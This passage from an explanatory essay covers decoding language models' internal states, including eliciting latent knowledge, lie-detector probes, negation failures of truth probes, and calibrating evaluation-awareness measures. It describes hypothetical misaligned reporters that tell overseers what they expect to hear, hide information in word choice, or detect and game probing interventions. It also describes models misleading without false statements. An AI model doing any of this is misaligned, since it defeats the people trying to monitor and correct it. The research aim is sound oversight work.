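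A speech decoder's training data is ambiguous in a similar way, because the cued sentence is both what was on the screen and what the participant was trying to say. But when T15 talks freely, there is no cued sentence, and he can say whether the decoded text is what he meant. In the vault example, nobody can tell the developers that the reporter is wrong.

Real probes can also fit the same labels equally well and then disagree on other cases, as Jayabahu's ally-trained probes did on rivals.

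### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that would work in the worst case. They propose a way of training the reporter, then try to imagine a network on which it would fail. If they can describe a plausible one, they reject the method, even if such a network is unlikely.

Researchers can first try to improve the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scenes. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these scenes wrong, but it could instead simulate a better observer who checks for every trick the operator might have thought of. AI assistants could teach people enough about the world to label harder scenes, but the predictor might still rely on facts that neither the people nor their assistants had discovered. People could even adopt the AI's own way of modelling the world, but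 that model might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond. Better labels let researchers trust the reporter on more cases, but in the worst case it still fails on tampering that the best available labellers can't detect.

Another approach is to change the training so that it favours the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels. The Alignment Research Center ran a competition for such ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe the main kinds of proposal and a counterexample to each.

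One proposal penalises reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, working faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. A human simulator would report the theft on every attempt except the last, when it would report that the diamond was safe. The direct translator's answers would hardly change. But the predictor might store facts as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would then change the activations only slightly while reversing the meaning, so the penalty could fall on the direct translator.

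Another proposal rewards the reporter if a second AI can use its answers, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's activations. The reporter could earn this reward with false answers by encoding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Natural-language autoencoders are trained in a similar way, and their output contained many false claims but little sign of hidden codes, so the method can fail even without such codes.

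Another idea is to change the predictor's activations just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the other answers are still plausible. The counterexample is a reporter that detects this kind of change and predicts what a person would expect to hear.

The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already listed. It then described new counterexamples, some of which required more pessimistic assumptions. These show that none of the proposed methods is guaranteed to work, but the methods might still work on the networks people build. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

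Lie detectors don't offer much reassurance so far. The activation-based detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models with verified hidden beliefs than on prompted lies, so success on labelled lies doesn't always extend to other lies. This doesn't show that the detectors had learned to simulate human judgement, because a detector can fail in many other ways.

### Whether a model has beliefs to decode

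The vault example assumes that the predictor represents something close to the human idea of a diamond. A similar assumption is reasonable for phonemes in speech decoding, because English speakers share them and researchers know how people produce them. It is much less clear that a language model has an internal state corresponding to "belief" or "intent".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs also worked on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B, training them on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on negated versions of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

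| Layer | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on negated facts | Accuracy on negated facts after extra training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that completely ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong whenever it had been right about the original statement. The original probes scored between 18% and the 50% expected by chance, so the negation probably affected their output, but not enough. They detected something other than truth that was related to truth in the training data.

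Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues that doesn't need labels. The probe p receives the activations for a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and training reduces

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe could give 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. Its score would be 0 + 0.01² = 0.0001, which is almost perfect, even though its outputs wouldn't depend on whether the sentences were true. Something very similar happened at two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55.2%.

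Better training data can fix mistakes like these, and the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues avoided several that older probes made. But Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that applies however well a probe performs. Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements they can label confidently, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" would therefore do just as well on the test. If researchers removed every such property from the data, they couldn't label the statements that were left.

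Even a probe that accurately predicts truth may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a person who predicts stock prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A state that tracks truth counts as the model's belief only if it also guides what the model does.

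In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Readings of the state should be mostly right on matters the model could be expected to know, and they should be logically consistent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both read as true. The same state should work across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A state can meet these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers can test all four, which gives them more information than a single accuracy score. The probes that made errors on statements containing "not" clearly fall short on coherence.

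Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than for true beliefs, but people still track the truth in many areas because it is useful. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore reject some critics' argument that there is nothing to find because a model only predicts words. Whether a model does track the truth is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer could be no.

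Deception is also harder to label because it isn't the same thing as lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some of the three open models it studied could reliably mislead without saying anything false. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss these replies. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they mean lying or deception before they collect labels, a choice that a speech researcher who cues the word "hi" doesn't face.

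### Moving a decoder between models

Models that write similar text can differ greatly inside. Levinstein and Herrmann compare them to the philosopher W. V. Quine's bushes, which are trimmed into the same elephant shape but have different branches underneath. Two models' activations are often lists of numbers of different lengths, so a probe for one model can't take the other's activations as input. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect a given position in the list to mean the same thing in both models. Goyal and colleagues, for example, trained a separate lie probe for each of their four models.

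Li and colleagues' explainers generally did better on targets whose activations resembled their own. This suggests that a decoder could sometimes be reused on a closely related model. However, the explainers received extra training on the target's features, so the result doesn't test direct transfer.

Speech decoders don't transfer easily between people either. Researchers fit a separate decoder to each participant, and the story decoder of Tang and colleagues did barely better than chance when trained on other people's scans. But the label for "hi" is the same two phonemes whether participant T12 or T15 tries to say it.

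Researchers often can't reuse a label for lying in this way. The same false sentence can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another, so they have to check the label again for each model. The available data also differ between models. Goyal and colleagues could test Llama on both lies from the convincing game and lies under harm pressure, but they could test Gemma on only the first kind, and Mistral and Qwen on only the second.

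These limits mostly mean more work for researchers. They can reuse their prompts and training method on a new model and collect new labels much faster than a patient could provide them, but they can't assume that a probe's success rate on one model will hold for another.

### Methods from neuroscience on a known chip

Speech decoding is one success of neuroscience, but the field's other methods don't necessarily explain how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested several of these methods on a classic computer chip. They observe that even with much better data about the brain, researchers couldn't check whether their conclusions were right. Researchers can check their conclusions about a chip because engineers designed it and understand it at every level, from individual transistors to the overall flow of logic.

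Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, a 6502 processor from the 1970s, while it ran three video games. In one experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started, much as neuroscientists study what a patient can no longer do after brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. These transistors perform simple operations that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this result that some are specialised for *Donkey Kong*, for instance.

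Jonas and Kording also applied methods that look for patterns in recorded activity. According to *A dynamical perspective*, an article on gene regulation, the techniques didn't give a satisfying explanation of how the processor worked. They had complete recordings and could run any experiment they liked, advantages that researchers also have with a language model.

The transistor experiment also shows how interventions can mislead. A part of a language model may be necessary for refusing harmful requests without being specific to refusal, just as a game can need a transistor that isn't specific to that game.

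But this result is less of a problem for decoding than for explanation. T15's decoder finds the right words without a full theory of how his brain produces speech. Similarly, someone could probably train a decoder to predict the picture on the screen from the chip's transistors without understanding the chip. An auditor needs an explanation to say why a model did something, but may not need one to warn that something is wrong.

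Researchers can also test a tool meant to explain how a system works by first trying it on one they already understand, such as the chip. The carry-swapping test by Mueller and colleagues is similar, except that the researchers have to guess how the model adds. A tool that fails on a known system is unlikely to be reliable on an unknown one. Success on a chip or a small network is less informative, because a large language model may work very differently.

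### Calibrating without an independent measurement

The early makers of thermometers had a similar problem. To check that a liquid expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted. Michel's *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* discusses the same difficulty in consciousness research, where the problem of how to know that a procedure measures what researchers intend it to measure is called the problem of coordination.

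His example is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate how clearly they saw something. He argues that ignoring the problem makes such ratings ambiguous. A reading of "evaluation awareness" is similarly ambiguous, since it could reflect a belief about being tested or just recognition that a prompt looks artificial.

If Michel is right in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, the lack of direct access to a quantity doesn't by itself make calibration impossible. He rejects two main versions of some sceptics' argument that nobody can calibrate a method for detecting consciousness because nothing independent can show that its results are accurate.

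*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that his account leaves two important worries unanswered. It recommends the "natural kind" method, in which researchers look for regularities in the evidence, ask what would best explain them, and use that explanation to decide which measurements to trust. They then collect more evidence and revise the explanation if necessary.

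Researchers could try this on evaluation awareness by measuring it with a probe, an NLA, the model's own reports and its behaviour. They could then change the situation in many ways and see whether the measures rise and fall together. If they do, and they also agree in new situations, it becomes more plausible that a single underlying state explains them. If they often disagree, researchers may have given one name to several states.

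Calibration should be easier with a model than with a person in one respect, because researchers can record everything that happens in the network, while a person's experience is private. But consciousness scientists can start from cases that almost nobody disputes, such as a person who is awake and describes a bright light in front of them. Researchers have no equally clear case of a language model that believes it is being tested.

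Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence when they could share errors. The NLAs for Claude models learned to write explanations from summaries by another Claude model. If a third Claude model then grades the explanations, all three may make the same mistakes about what a model would be thinking.
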